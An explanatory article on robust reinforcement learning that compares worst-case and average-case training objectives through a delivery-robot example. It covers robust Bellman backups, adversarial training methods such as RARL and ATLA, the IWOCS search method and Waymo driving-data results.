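# Robust reinforcement learning: optimising for the worst case or training on typical scenarios

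## What separates worst-case training from training on typical scenarios?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Robust reinforcement learning deals with agents that must work in conditions other than the ones they trained in. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022) defines robustness as the ability to handle variation or uncertainty in the environment. Designers can train the agent either to do well on average over the situations it usually meets, or to do as well as possible in the worst situation within a range they set beforehand. The same robot can behave very differently depending on which method they use.

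### A delivery robot

A robot that carries parcels along pavements is always in some state, which includes its position, its battery level, and the people and kerbs around it. It takes an action, such as driving forward, turning or waiting, and the world moves to a new state, partly by chance. On dry paving, driving forward might move the robot one metre with probability 0.95 and leave its wheels spinning with probability 0.05. These numbers are transition probabilities, and together they make up the environment's dynamics. After each step the robot receives a reward, a number set by its designers, with points for a delivered parcel, a small deduction for every minute and a large one for a collision. A model made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

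The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. The return is the total reward the policy collects in one episode, here one delivery. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value.

Trial and error on a real pavement is slow, and the errors cost money, so much of the training happens in a simulator. Jaques and Dennis (2021) explain in *PAIRED* that the agent learns whatever the simulator contains and tends to do badly on tasks that differ from it even slightly. The nominal environment is the simulator as specified for training, with no added disturbance. A scenario, called a level in work on games and mazes, is one fully specified version of the environment (this street layout, this much rain, this load).

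### The two objectives

Even within a single scenario the return varies from run to run, because the transitions involve chance. The usual measure of a policy is therefore its expected return:

$$J(\pi, m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, m\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $m$ is the scenario, $t$ counts time steps up to the last one, $T$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random events within the scenario.

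The expected-return objective averages once more, this time over scenarios:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{m} p(m)\, J(\pi, m)$$

The term $p(m)$ is the probability of scenario $m$, and $\max_\pi$ means finding the policy that makes the sum as large as possible. If $p$ matches how often each scenario occurs in deployment, this is training on typical scenarios. Domain randomisation is a common version. It varies the simulator's parameters at random between training episodes, and training maximises the policy's average performance across them. However, the parameters are often drawn uniformly, which doesn't match how often different conditions occur on real streets.

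The worst-case objective, also known as the max-min objective, puts a minimum where the average was:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{m \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, m)$$

$\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set, the environments the designers want to protect against. The inner minimum is a given policy's worst result across $\mathcal{U}$, and the outer maximum selects the policy whose worst result is highest. The formula assigns no probabilities to the environments. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game in which the agent selects actions to raise the reward, while an imaginary opponent, "nature", selects transition probabilities from the set to lower it.

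The designers decide what goes into $\mathcal{U}$. They often include every environment within some distance of the nominal one, and that distance is the set's radius. They also decide whether transition probabilities can vary independently or must be linked. In one small example from Suilen and colleagues, three transition probabilities range freely between 0.1 and 0.9, while in another, one probability must be exactly twice another. A set is rectangular if the worst case can be chosen independently for each state, or for each state and action. A rectangular set would allow the pavement to be icy exactly where the robot brakes and, on the same morning, dry ten metres ahead.

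The worst case here means the least favourable probabilities in the uncertainty set, not the worst possible outcome. Suppose the robot tips over at a kerb with probability 0.01 in the nominal environment, and the uncertainty set allows anything up to 0.03. The max-min objective evaluates the policy as if the risk of tipping over were 3 per cent. An older scheme by Heger, which Moos and colleagues discuss, instead assumed the worst outcome of every transition, so it treated any possible fall as certain.

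### Three policies and three different winners

Now suppose the robot faces three scenarios. Routine deliveries make up 90 per cent, disturbed ones (rain, crowds, a closed pavement) 9 per cent, and hostile ones, in which someone tries to make the robot fail, 1 per cent. The designers have three candidate policies. Fast takes the shortest route at full speed, Careful drives slowly everywhere, and Mixed drives quickly on clear stretches and slows near people. The returns are made up for illustration.

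| Policy | Routine (0.90) | Disturbed (0.09) | Hostile (0.01) | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 60 | 0 | 95.4 | 0 | 40 |
| Careful | 60 | 55 | 40 | 59.35 | 40 | 40 |
| Mixed | 90 | 70 | 30 | 87.6 | 30 | 10 |

Fast has the highest average return, 0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 60 + 0.01 × 0 = 95.4. Careful has the highest worst-case return, 40. Mixed has the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the best return achievable in a scenario and the policy's return there. The best achievable returns are 100, 70 and 40, so Mixed's regrets are 10, 0 and 10. The largest regret is 40 for both Fast, in the hostile scenario, and Careful, in the routine one.

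Calculation alone cannot settle which of these answers is right. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, sets out the same criteria and notes that nearly everyone agrees on rejecting an option if another is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. That principle rules out none of the three policies in the table, because each is the best of them in at least one state. Manski sees no clearly best way to choose among the options that remain.

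Over 10,000 deliveries, Careful earns 4,000 more points than Fast in the 100 hostile runs and 364,500 fewer in the other 9,900. On these figures, Careful is a far worse choice, but there are two ways to defend it. The first is to doubt that only 1 per cent of runs are hostile. If the hostile share rises while the other two scenarios keep their ratio of ten to one, Mixed has a higher average return than Fast once hostile runs pass about 21 per cent, and Careful has the highest only beyond about 74 per cent. The second is to argue that a return of 0 understates the harm. If Fast injures a pedestrian in the hostile scenario and the designers score that at −10,000, its average drops to −4.6 and Mixed has the highest average without any worst-case rule. Training for expected return can account for disasters, provided that the reward reflects them, their probabilities are roughly right and they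 occur in training often enough for the agent to learn from them.

The classical argument for the worst-case rule is that the probabilities can't be trusted. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) treated the lowest average loss as the optimum when the decision maker knows the probabilities of the different states of the world. When those probabilities are unknown or do not exist, he considered it reasonable to choose the minimax solution, which makes the largest expected loss as small as possible. (Minimax on losses is the same rule as max-min on rewards, with the sign flipped.) Wald also proved, under fairly weak conditions, that a minimax solution has the lowest average loss under some "least favourable" set of probabilities. In the table, that set puts all the weight on the hostile scenario, so choosing Careful by the worst-case rule amounts to planning as if every delivery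 were hostile.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses two payoff tables to show how choosing by worst case and choosing by average can each select a poor policy. In the first table, one policy returns 0 in both of two scenarios, and its rival returns 100 in one and −1 in the other. The worst-case rule selects the policy that always returns 0, giving up 100 to avoid losing 1. In the second table, a safe policy returns 75 in all five scenarios. Each of its five rivals returns 0 in a different scenario and 100 in the other four. With equal weights the rivals average 80, so the average favours a policy that fails in one scenario over one that never fails. Changing the weights does not help, because under any probabilities at least one rival still averages 80 or more.

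Both rules also depend heavily on the list of scenarios. Removing the hostile column changes the worst-case winner from Careful to Mixed, whose lowest return is then 70. If the designers add a scenario in which a locked gate makes delivery impossible, every policy returns 0 there, so all three tie on their worst case and the rule can't choose between them. The average is just as sensitive to its weights, so training on the average doesn't determine a policy until someone specifies them. If the designers used domain randomisation and drew the three original scenarios equally often, Mixed would average 63.3, Fast 53.3 and Careful 51.7.

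### What can vary, and who varies it

Several things can go wrong within a single scenario. The theory concentrates on changes in dynamics, such as wet leaves reducing friction or a heavy parcel lengthening the stopping distance. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than sixty test tasks, separates changes in the robot's own body from changes in its surroundings, such as wind or human interference.

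An agent's observations can be wrong even when the environment hasn't changed. If a camera places the kerb 20 centimetres from its true position, a policy that works well for the true state will act on a false one. The action carried out can also differ from the one the policy chose. Moos and colleagues describe two models of this by Tessler and colleagues. In the first, an opponent adds a constant bias to every action, like an unexpected weight on a robot arm. In the second, the opponent takes control with a small probability at each step, like a sudden shove.

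Rewards can vary in two ways that are easy to confuse. Noise in the reward signal misleads the learner about how well it is doing. A change in the reward itself alters which policy is best, for example if customers turn out to care more about punctuality than the designers assumed. Finally, the behaviour of other agents can vary, including cyclists, pedestrians and a rival firm's robots. If these agents learn too, the robot's environment keeps changing, and the changes can be responses to what the robot does.

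*RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of 17 robust learning algorithms, adds delays in the control loop and changes in what the task means to the list. The categories overlap. Moos and colleagues observe that a drop in friction has much the same effect as a push from behind. Similarly, tampering with an action changes the transition probabilities that the agent experiences. Even so, protection against one kind of disturbance does not automatically carry over to another, and Gu and colleagues attribute part of the fragility of existing policies to designs that address only one kind.

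Each of these disturbances can be random or chosen by an adversary. Suppose the robot's position sensor can be off by 10 centimetres to either side. If the error falls left or right at random, independently each time, the average error over 50 readings is typically about 1.4 centimetres. An adversary working within the same limit can push all 50 readings towards the road, for an average error of 10 centimetres, or introduce errors only when the robot is beside the kerb. Designers often use the adversary as a search procedure, training a second program to find whatever hurts the policy most within the permitted limits, so it need not represent a malicious person.

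In an early experiment described by Moos and colleagues, Littman trained four players at a simple football game on a grid. Two learned by ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and two by a minimax version, which assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply. In each pair, one player practised against random moves and the other against a copy of itself. All four comfortably beat a random opponent. Littman then froze each player and trained a new challenger to beat it. The ordinary learners won no games against these challengers, while the minimax learners won about 35 per cent. However, of the two players that had practised against random moves, the minimax learner did worse than the ordinary one against a random opponent.

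### Where the worst-case rule came from

Wald developed the rule in papers published in 1939 and 1945 and in a 1950 book. The book treats statistics as a game in which Nature picks the true state of the world and the experimenter picks a procedure without seeing it. According to the University of St Andrews biography of Wald, there was some dispute about how much of this he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games.

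In the 1980s, control theorists developed H-infinity control, which designs a controller to minimise the system's sensitivity to the worst possible disturbance. Others showed that this too is a minimax game. Moos and colleagues report that researchers had been studying Markov decision processes with imprecisely known transition probabilities since the 1970s.

The robust Markov decision process took its standard form in 2005. Iyengar (2005) attached a set of possible transition probabilities to each state and action, to make the policy less sensitive to errors in any single estimate. Nilim and El Ghaoui published a closely related treatment the same year, and both papers showed that for rectangular sets, a modified form of dynamic programming finds the best worst-case policy with little more computation than usual. Also in 2005, Morimoto and Doya brought ideas from H-infinity control into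 reinforcement learning by training a "disturber" to act against the agent. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) still starts from the 2005 max-min problem, but criticises it as too pessimistic because it assumes an adversarial environment.

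## How is a policy trained for the worst case?

If every state and action of a problem fits in a table, a computer can find the best worst-case policy exactly by dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. A robot with a camera has far too many states for a table, so its designers train a neural network instead, usually against a second network that learns to make the first one fail. This method works on much larger problems, but its guarantees are far weaker.

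### The robust Bellman equation

A robust Markov decision process has the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor as an ordinary one, but replaces the single table of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set. Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* assigns a set, written here as $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$, to each state $s$ and action $a$.

In the ordinary problem, let $V(s)$ be the return that the best policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

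$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

For each action, the sum averages over the possible next states $s'$, counting the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. The maximum then picks the best action. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

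The agent values each action under the least favourable probabilities in that action's uncertainty set, then takes the action with the highest value. This calculation at a single state is called a robust backup. Robust value iteration starts from any table of values, performs a robust backup at every state, and repeats this until the values stop changing.

### One backup, worked through

Suppose the delivery robot is about to cross a side street at speed. It has a 0.9 probability of getting across, which is worth 10, and a 0.1 probability of failing, which is worth 0. (Both values include the reward for the step and the discount.) The nominal value of crossing is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

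The designers don't fully trust the 0.9, so they allow any probabilities within a total-variation distance of 0.2. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$d(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} |p(s') - q(s')|$$

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. The most damaging move shifts 0.2 from success to failure. Success then has probability 0.7 and failure 0.3, so the value falls from 9 to 7.

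This lower estimate affects the robot's choice only if it has an alternative. Suppose it can also cross slowly, which is worth 8 with probability 0.9 and 7 with probability 0.1, or 7.9 on average. Moving 0.2 of the probability to the poorer outcome lowers this only to 7.7. An ordinary backup picks the fast crossing (9 against 7.9), and the robust backup picks the slow one (7.7 against 7). Each 0.1 of radius lowers the value of the fast crossing by 1 and that of the slow one by 0.1, so the robust backup switches to the slow crossing at a radius of about 0.12.

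With more than two outcomes, the adversary takes probability from the most valuable outcome first, then from the next most valuable if that runs out, and adds all it took to the worst outcome. The worst outcome can be one that never occurs in the simulator, provided it is on the list of possible next states. Some other distances rule this out, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if an outcome with nominal probability zero gets any probability.

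The backups of earlier states then use this result. If the robot has to make two fast crossings in a row, the nominal value without discounting is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the robust value is 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. The adversary can shift the full 0.2 of probability at each street, which is one reason rectangular sets make policies over-cautious.

### Why the set has to be rectangular

The backup finds the least favourable probabilities at each state separately. This is valid only if the uncertainty set includes an environment that combines all these choices, as a rectangular set does by definition.

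Julien Grand-Clément (2026), in an introduction to the subject also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a small example of what goes wrong when the worst case is calculated separately for states that share an unknown. Two states depend on the same unknown number $p$, between 0 and 1, and each episode lasts one step. In state A, the best action returns 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise. In state B, the agent can decline to play, which returns 0, or gamble, which returns 1 with probability $p$ and $-1$ otherwise. The worst case is $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ for a gamble in B. A state-by-state calculation uses both values at once, although $p$ can have only one, so it gives each state a value of 0 and produces a policy that always declines in B.

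But suppose an episode is equally likely to start in A or B, and the agent gambles half the time in B. If $p$ is 0, it earns 1 in A and loses 0.5 on average in B. If $p$ is 1, it earns nothing in A and gains 0.5 on average in B. The overall average is 0.25 for every $p$ from 0 to 1, which is better than the 0 that declining would guarantee. The right action in B depends on how likely the agent was to start in A, and step-by-step dynamic programming cannot take that into account.

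For general linked sets, even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method whose running time grows only polynomially with problem size. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that turns a routing puzzle into a robust evaluation. In a network of one-way streets, the agent earns 1 each time it is at the depot. The adversary sets the probability of each turn to keep the agent away from the depot, but the probabilities leading into each junction must also add up to 1, which links all the junctions. The agent would earn least if the adversary could send it through every other junction once before returning to the depot. Anyone who can compute the worst case can therefore tell whether the network contains such a tour, which is a well-known hard problem.

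A rectangular set removes this difficulty. When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can solve. The adversary's action in each state is a choice of transition probabilities from the set, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The neural-network methods below rely on the same observation.

The best policy depends on how independently the adversary can choose. If it can choose separately for every state and action, at least one best policy always takes the same action in a given state. If it can choose separately only for each state, the agent may have to randomise. Suppose the adversary can put ice on either the left path or the right path, but not both. If a robot always goes left, the adversary can put the ice there, so tossing a coin is safer. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states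 and two actions, the best policy takes one of the actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 73 per cent.

Memory can also help. In another of his examples, the adversary picks one of two opposite environments, and the agent doesn't know which. The best policy without memory tosses a coin at every decision, which guarantees a return of about 2.37 with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy with memory tosses the coin once and uses the result to choose correctly from then on, which guarantees about 4.29. This works only if the environment doesn't change. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) distinguish a static model, in which the adversary fixes the transition probabilities for the whole episode, from a dynamic model, in which it can change them at every step. They note that Iyengar proved the two models have the same worst case if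 the set is rectangular by state and action and the agent uses a policy without memory.

### Why the updates converge

If two tables of values differ by at most 5 in any state, their average next-state values under any one set of transition probabilities also differ by at most 5, and discounting at 0.99 reduces that limit to 4.95. Taking a minimum over the same uncertainty set, and then a maximum over the same actions, can't widen the gap. When one of the tables is the true solution, the gap is the other table's error, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction, and *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves the property for uncertainty sets that are rectangular by state and for those that are rectangular by state and action.

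With a discount factor of 0.9, 66 sweeps of robust value iteration are enough to cut the error by a factor of a thousand; with 0.99, it takes 688. The same bound applies to ordinary value iteration, but each robust sweep takes more computation because every backup contains a minimisation. For a total-variation ball, this minimisation requires little more than sorting the outcomes by value.

Small errors in the values can lead to larger errors in the policy. Grand-Clément shows that if every value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the policy read from the table can fall short of the best one by up to $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.99 that is 198 times $\epsilon$, so it helps to continue the sweeps for a while after the values seem to have settled.

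Once the designers have computed the policy's worst-case expected return over the set of environments, they have a lower bound on its expected return in every environment in the set. If they built the set from data so that it contains the true environment with probability 95 per cent, the bound holds in the true environment with at least that probability. There is no guarantee for environments outside the set.

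### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

None of this is practical for a robot with continuous joints. The half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner often used in tests, has a state of 17 numbers. Dividing each number into just ten levels would give 10<sup>17</sup> states. A neural network can represent a policy for such a robot, but nobody can then compute the inner minimum exactly, so researchers usually train a second network to approximate it.

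Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, did this with physical forces. Their method, RARL, extends the likeness between changed friction and a push to simulator errors in general. The adversary therefore pushes the robot at places the designers choose beforehand, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or the torso and both feet of the half-cheetah. At every time step the policy and the adversary observe the same state and act simultaneously. The policy receives the task's reward and the adversary receives its negative. Training goes as follows:

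1. Give both networks random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary, run episodes in which both act, and use the rewards to improve the policy.
3. Freeze the policy, run more episodes, and use the reversed rewards to improve the adversary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

The adversary has to keep learning because a policy trained against a fixed one could simply overfit to its habits.

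The adversary's maximum force sets how much disturbance the policy is trained against, as the radius does for an uncertainty set. If the maximum is zero, RARL is ordinary training. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an overly strong adversary can prevent the robot from ever completing the task.

The adversary sometimes learned subtle attacks. One of the tasks is to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the cart stood still and the pole was already leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling, and risked running off the end of its track. The more obvious attack, a backward push, would have done less harm because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

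In theory, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. At this equilibrium, the policy has the highest possible worst-case return over the permitted forces. However, RARL comes with no proof that two neural networks trained in turn will reach it. Even if they did, the guarantee would cover a slippery floor or a heavier load only to the extent that pushes at the chosen points can imitate their effects.

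The method has changed little since. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to small unmanned aircraft, with the same alternation but a different optimiser. Other methods let the adversary alter the physics directly. In M2TD3, one of the methods Zouitine and colleagues compare with their own, the network that estimates returns also takes the environment's parameters, such as friction or mass, as input. Its gradient with respect to each parameter indicates which way to change that parameter to make the policy perform worse.

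### Adversaries that tamper with observations

RARL changes what happens to the robot, whereas a faulty or hacked sensor changes only what the robot observes, so it needs a different model. Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. At each step, an adversary sees the true state $s$ and picks a false one from an allowed set $B(s)$. The agent acts on the false state, but the environment moves on from the true one. For the position sensor that can be off by 10 centimetres, $B(s)$ contains every position within 10 centimetres of the true one.

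When the policy is fixed, the adversary again faces an ordinary decision problem, with false observations as its actions. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang and colleagues showed that an optimal adversary exists, which minimises the policy's expected return from every state at once.

For the agent, however, the 2020 paper found that there may be no stationary policy, meaning one without memory, that is best from every state. Suppose the road is either to the robot's left or to its right, and the adversary can make each situation look like the other. A robot that always steers right is safe when the road is on the left but fails when it is on the right, and the reverse is true of one that always steers left. A robot that trusts its sensors fails in both cases, since the adversary swaps the readings. No policy is reliably safe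 in both cases, so none is best from every state. Solving the robust Bellman equation avoids such conflicts by choosing the best action for each state separately, but here the agent doesn't know which state it is in.

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), seeks an approximate solution to this problem. It freezes the policy while training an adversary to choose the most damaging observations within $B(s)$, then freezes the adversary while training the policy on those false observations, and repeats. *RobustRLlib* classifies it separately from RARL because only the policy's input changes and the physics stays nominal. ATLA's guarantee is that an optimal adversary exists for a fixed policy, and it doesn't cover the network trained to approximate that adversary or the final policy.

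The alternation also adds training steps. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), ATLA and a similar later method take twice the usual number, and they can learn only from fresh episodes, not stored ones. WocaR-RL avoids the extra steps by estimating worst-case returns without training an adversary.

### Why a learned adversary only estimates the worst case

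Suppose a policy averages 80 against a trained adversary that stays within the permitted limits. Its worst-case return is then at most 80, but it could be 79, or 20 if the adversary missed a much stronger attack. A learned adversary therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case return, and only the exact methods give a lower bound. If the adversary is badly trained, the upper bound is too high and the policy looks more robust than it is.

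An adversary trained to find the worst case may fail to find it. It learns by trial and error, so it can converge on a weak attack, or training can end before it finds the unusual push that topples a robot. The number of possible attacks can also be enormous. A small camera image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 values that the adversary could change at every time step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, a 2021 workshop paper on such attacks, says that hand-designed rules may miss the strongest adversary, while reinforcement learning can find it in principle but may become intractable.

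The learned adversary in the ATLA paper was much stronger than earlier attacks on observations, so published tests that relied on those attacks had made policies look more robust than they were. A still stronger adversary may exist, so tests against this one could also overstate robustness.

It is sensible to freeze the finished policy and train a new adversary against it from scratch. Pinto and colleagues did this in one of their tests, and Littman's challengers in the football game served the same purpose. Repeating this several times and keeping the policy's lowest score gives a better estimate of its worst-case performance, but not a guarantee.

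### How alternating training cycles or stalls

Even if the adversary learns well, the policy and the adversary may not converge. In one simple game, the policy controls a number $x$, the adversary controls a number $y$, and the return is $x$ times $y$. The safe choice is $x = 0$, which guarantees a return of 0, while any other $x$ lets the adversary make the return negative. Suppose the two sides take turns following their gradients in steps of size 1, so that the policy adds $y$ to $x$ and then the adversary subtracts the new $x$ from $y$. Starting from (1, 0), the pair moves to (1, −1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1), then returns to (1, 0) in the sixth round and repeats the cycle forever. Smaller steps give smoother orbits but never reach the centre.

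Each update in this game is an improvement against the current opponent, but together the updates make no progress. A robot could similarly learn to brace against pushes from the left, lose the habit once the adversary switches to the right, and then have to relearn it. Averaging over the rounds would give the right answer here, since both numbers average 0, but a network's final parameters don't contain such an average.

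*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites work by Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind ATLA), who found that RARL could be unstable and have trouble converging even in linear-quadratic problems. These have linear dynamics and quadratic costs and are about the simplest problems in control theory, so RARL's successes on simulated runners are weak evidence of when it can be trusted.

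Training can also stall. If the adversary gets too strong too early, the robot falls over within a second whatever it does, so every action earns the same poor reward and the policy has nothing to learn from. Zouitine and colleagues describe another case, in which both networks reach a point where small changes to their parameters no longer help, although a larger change would. This can look like an equilibrium, but it isn't one. The contraction argument doesn't rule it out, because that argument applies to a table in which each state's value and action can change independently, whereas a network's parameters affect all states together. With networks, the return is usually neither concave in the policy's parameters nor convex in the adversary's, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that this can make finding the equilibrium prohibitively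 hard.

That paper's remedy is to reward both sides for acting somewhat randomly, and to start with an erratic adversary that becomes more calculating during training. Other researchers train the policy against a population of adversaries, so that it doesn't forget one attack while learning to resist another. RARL treats the two sides as moving simultaneously. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) instead uses a game in which a leader commits first and a follower responds, so the leader's updates can account for that response. This is closer to the max-min objective, where the policy is chosen first and the worst case depends on it.

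### Collecting worst cases one at a time

Zouitine and colleagues drop the two-player game. Their method, IWOCS (incremental worst-case search), varies physical parameters such as mass and friction but holds them fixed within each episode. It relies on a theorem about rectangular sets. Under mild conditions, the best return an agent can guarantee before knowing the environment equals the lowest return it would get if it could adapt its policy perfectly to each environment. Finding the environment with that lowest return would therefore give the worst-case value, and the training during the search is ordinary reinforcement learning.

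Write $T_0, T_1, \dots$ for the environments on the list and $Q^*_{T_j}(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ of environment $T_j$ and acting optimally afterwards. The method goes like this:

1. Put the nominal environment on the list and train an ordinary agent in it.
2. Score every action by its lowest value over the list, $Q_i(s,a) = \min_{j \le i} Q^*_{T_j}(s,a)$. The candidate policy takes the action with the highest score.
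3. Search the uncertainty set for the environment in which this candidate has the lowest return.
4. If that return matches what $Q_i$ predicted at the starting state, stop. Otherwise add the environment to the list, train a new ordinary agent in it, and go back to step 2.

The policy and the adversary never learn at the same time, so they can't get stuck in a cycle of adapting to each other. Each new environment can only lower the scores $Q_i$, and with exact values the scores can't fall below the true robust values, so they must converge. They may not converge to the robust values, though, because the method stops when the search returns an environment already on the list, even if the candidate policy doesn't have the best worst-case performance.

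One test of IWOCS used a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal through one of three corridors. Wind could knock the agent back with probability $\alpha$, $\alpha^3$ or $\alpha^6$, where $\alpha$ could be anything up to 0.5. IWOCS found the worst case in two rounds and arrived at the same value as robust value iteration.

The method needs some changes to work with neural networks. An agent trained on an icy floor visits different states from one trained on a dry floor, and its value estimates are unreliable in states it has never visited. Zouitine and colleagues therefore train a next-state prediction model for each environment on the list. When a model's prediction is far off, they ignore the corresponding value estimate, and if no estimate is usable, the robot uses a policy trained with domain randomisation. They use an evolutionary algorithm to search for the worst environment.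 The theorem doesn't strictly apply, since the simulated robots they tested have linked parameters and the uncertainty sets aren't rectangular.

IWOCS beat the alternating methods on worst-case return in most of their tasks, but it sometimes stopped early. In four of ten runs with a simulated humanoid learning to stand up, the second search returned the same mass and friction as the first, which ended the method. It did poorly on a four-legged "ant", whose parameter range included almost no mass and almost no friction. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that the ant's movements under those conditions were so chaotic that the agent learned little from them. When they replaced the evolutionary search with a plain grid over the whole parameter range, average worst-case scores rose slightly, which suggests that the evolutionary search had been missing some of the worst environments. A grid is feasible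 for two or three parameters, but ten parameters with ten values each would mean testing ten billion environments.

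## What does training on typical scenarios miss?

Training for expected return needs no adversary or uncertainty set, so the policy doesn't have to adapt to an opponent that changes during training. But expected return weights each scenario by how often it occurs, and the most dangerous scenarios are often very rare.

### The arithmetic of a rare hazard

Suppose a child runs in front of the delivery robot in 1 episode in 10,000, and the designers have scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that ignores children loses at most 1 in each of those episodes, which lowers its average return by at most 0.0001. If watching for children makes the robot hesitate beside every parked van, and this lowers its return by 0.001 in each ordinary episode, the policy with the highest average return ignores children.

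A large enough penalty reverses this, as in the earlier example of the injured pedestrian. With a penalty of 1,000 for hitting a child, ignoring children lowers the average reward by about 0.1 per episode. But the robot still has to learn how to avoid them, and a million training episodes contain only about 100 examples. A run of 10,000 episodes has a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

When returns range from 0 to 1, the loss is also hard to detect in average returns. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.3, distinguishing two policies whose average returns differ by 0.0001 takes about 70 million episodes of each. Learning algorithms need fewer episodes because they can link a bad outcome to the actions just before it, but they have very few bad outcomes to learn from.

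Making the hazard more frequent in training raises its probability $p(m)$, which gives it more weight in the average and gives the agent more examples to learn from. Rare scenarios can also be the only ones that distinguish the intended goal from a similar wrong one. In that case, an agent can learn the wrong goal while barely reducing its average return.

### Easy and hard driving at Waymo

Most recorded driving is uneventful. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) looked through a random sample of recordings from Waymo, the self-driving car company where they worked. In about half, Waymo's car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, others were moving but not necessarily close enough to matter.

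One study examined which driving data is worth training on, using over 14,000 hours of driving cut into more than five million ten-second segments. The driving policy learned by imitation. A second network learned to distinguish the policy's driving from recorded expert driving, and the policy learned to make its driving harder to distinguish. The policy received no reward for avoiding collisions, so the study is evidence about the choice of training data and only indirectly about reinforcement learning.

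Bronstein and colleagues trained another network to estimate how difficult each segment was, using 5,600 segments in which earlier Waymo software had crashed or nearly crashed in simulation and 80,000 in which it hadn't. They divided the training segments into ten equal groups by difficulty score and trained ten copies of the policy on each of several selections of segments. The main test used 20,000 segments drawn at random, with the other road users replaying their recorded movements.

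| Training data | Collisions | Left the route | Left the road | Route progress | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 1.38% | 0.73% | 81.2% | 3.33% |
| A random tenth | 1.50% | 1.34% | 0.67% | 81.1% | 3.28% |
| The easiest tenth | 4.15% | 1.14% | 0.98% | 81.9% | 5.91% |
| The hardest tenth | 1.23% | 1.33% | 0.74% | 78.0% | 3.10% |
| Fixed mix, mostly hard | 1.17% | 1.35% | 0.75% | 80.7% | 3.07% |
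| Gradual shift towards hard | 1.25% | 1.19% | 0.74% | 80.5% | 2.92% |

Route progress is the distance the policy covered as a share of the distance the recorded driver covered.

Bronstein and colleagues found that training on ten times as much ordinary driving made no measurable difference. A policy trained on the easiest tenth of the driving data had nearly three times as many collisions as one trained on a random tenth, although it was the best at following its route. They suspect that it had overfitted to the route because easy segments contain little else to learn from.

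Training on the hardest tenth reduced collisions, but the policy covered about three percentage points less of the route. On easy segments it did no better than the policy trained on a random tenth, or did worse, particularly at staying on the route and on the road. The gradual schedule avoided most of these problems. It began by sampling all ten groups equally and ended with about 35 per cent of its segments from the hardest group and 1 per cent from the easiest. Its policy had the lowest overall failure rate of the six, though on the hardest segments it still collided more often than the policy trained only on hard ones.

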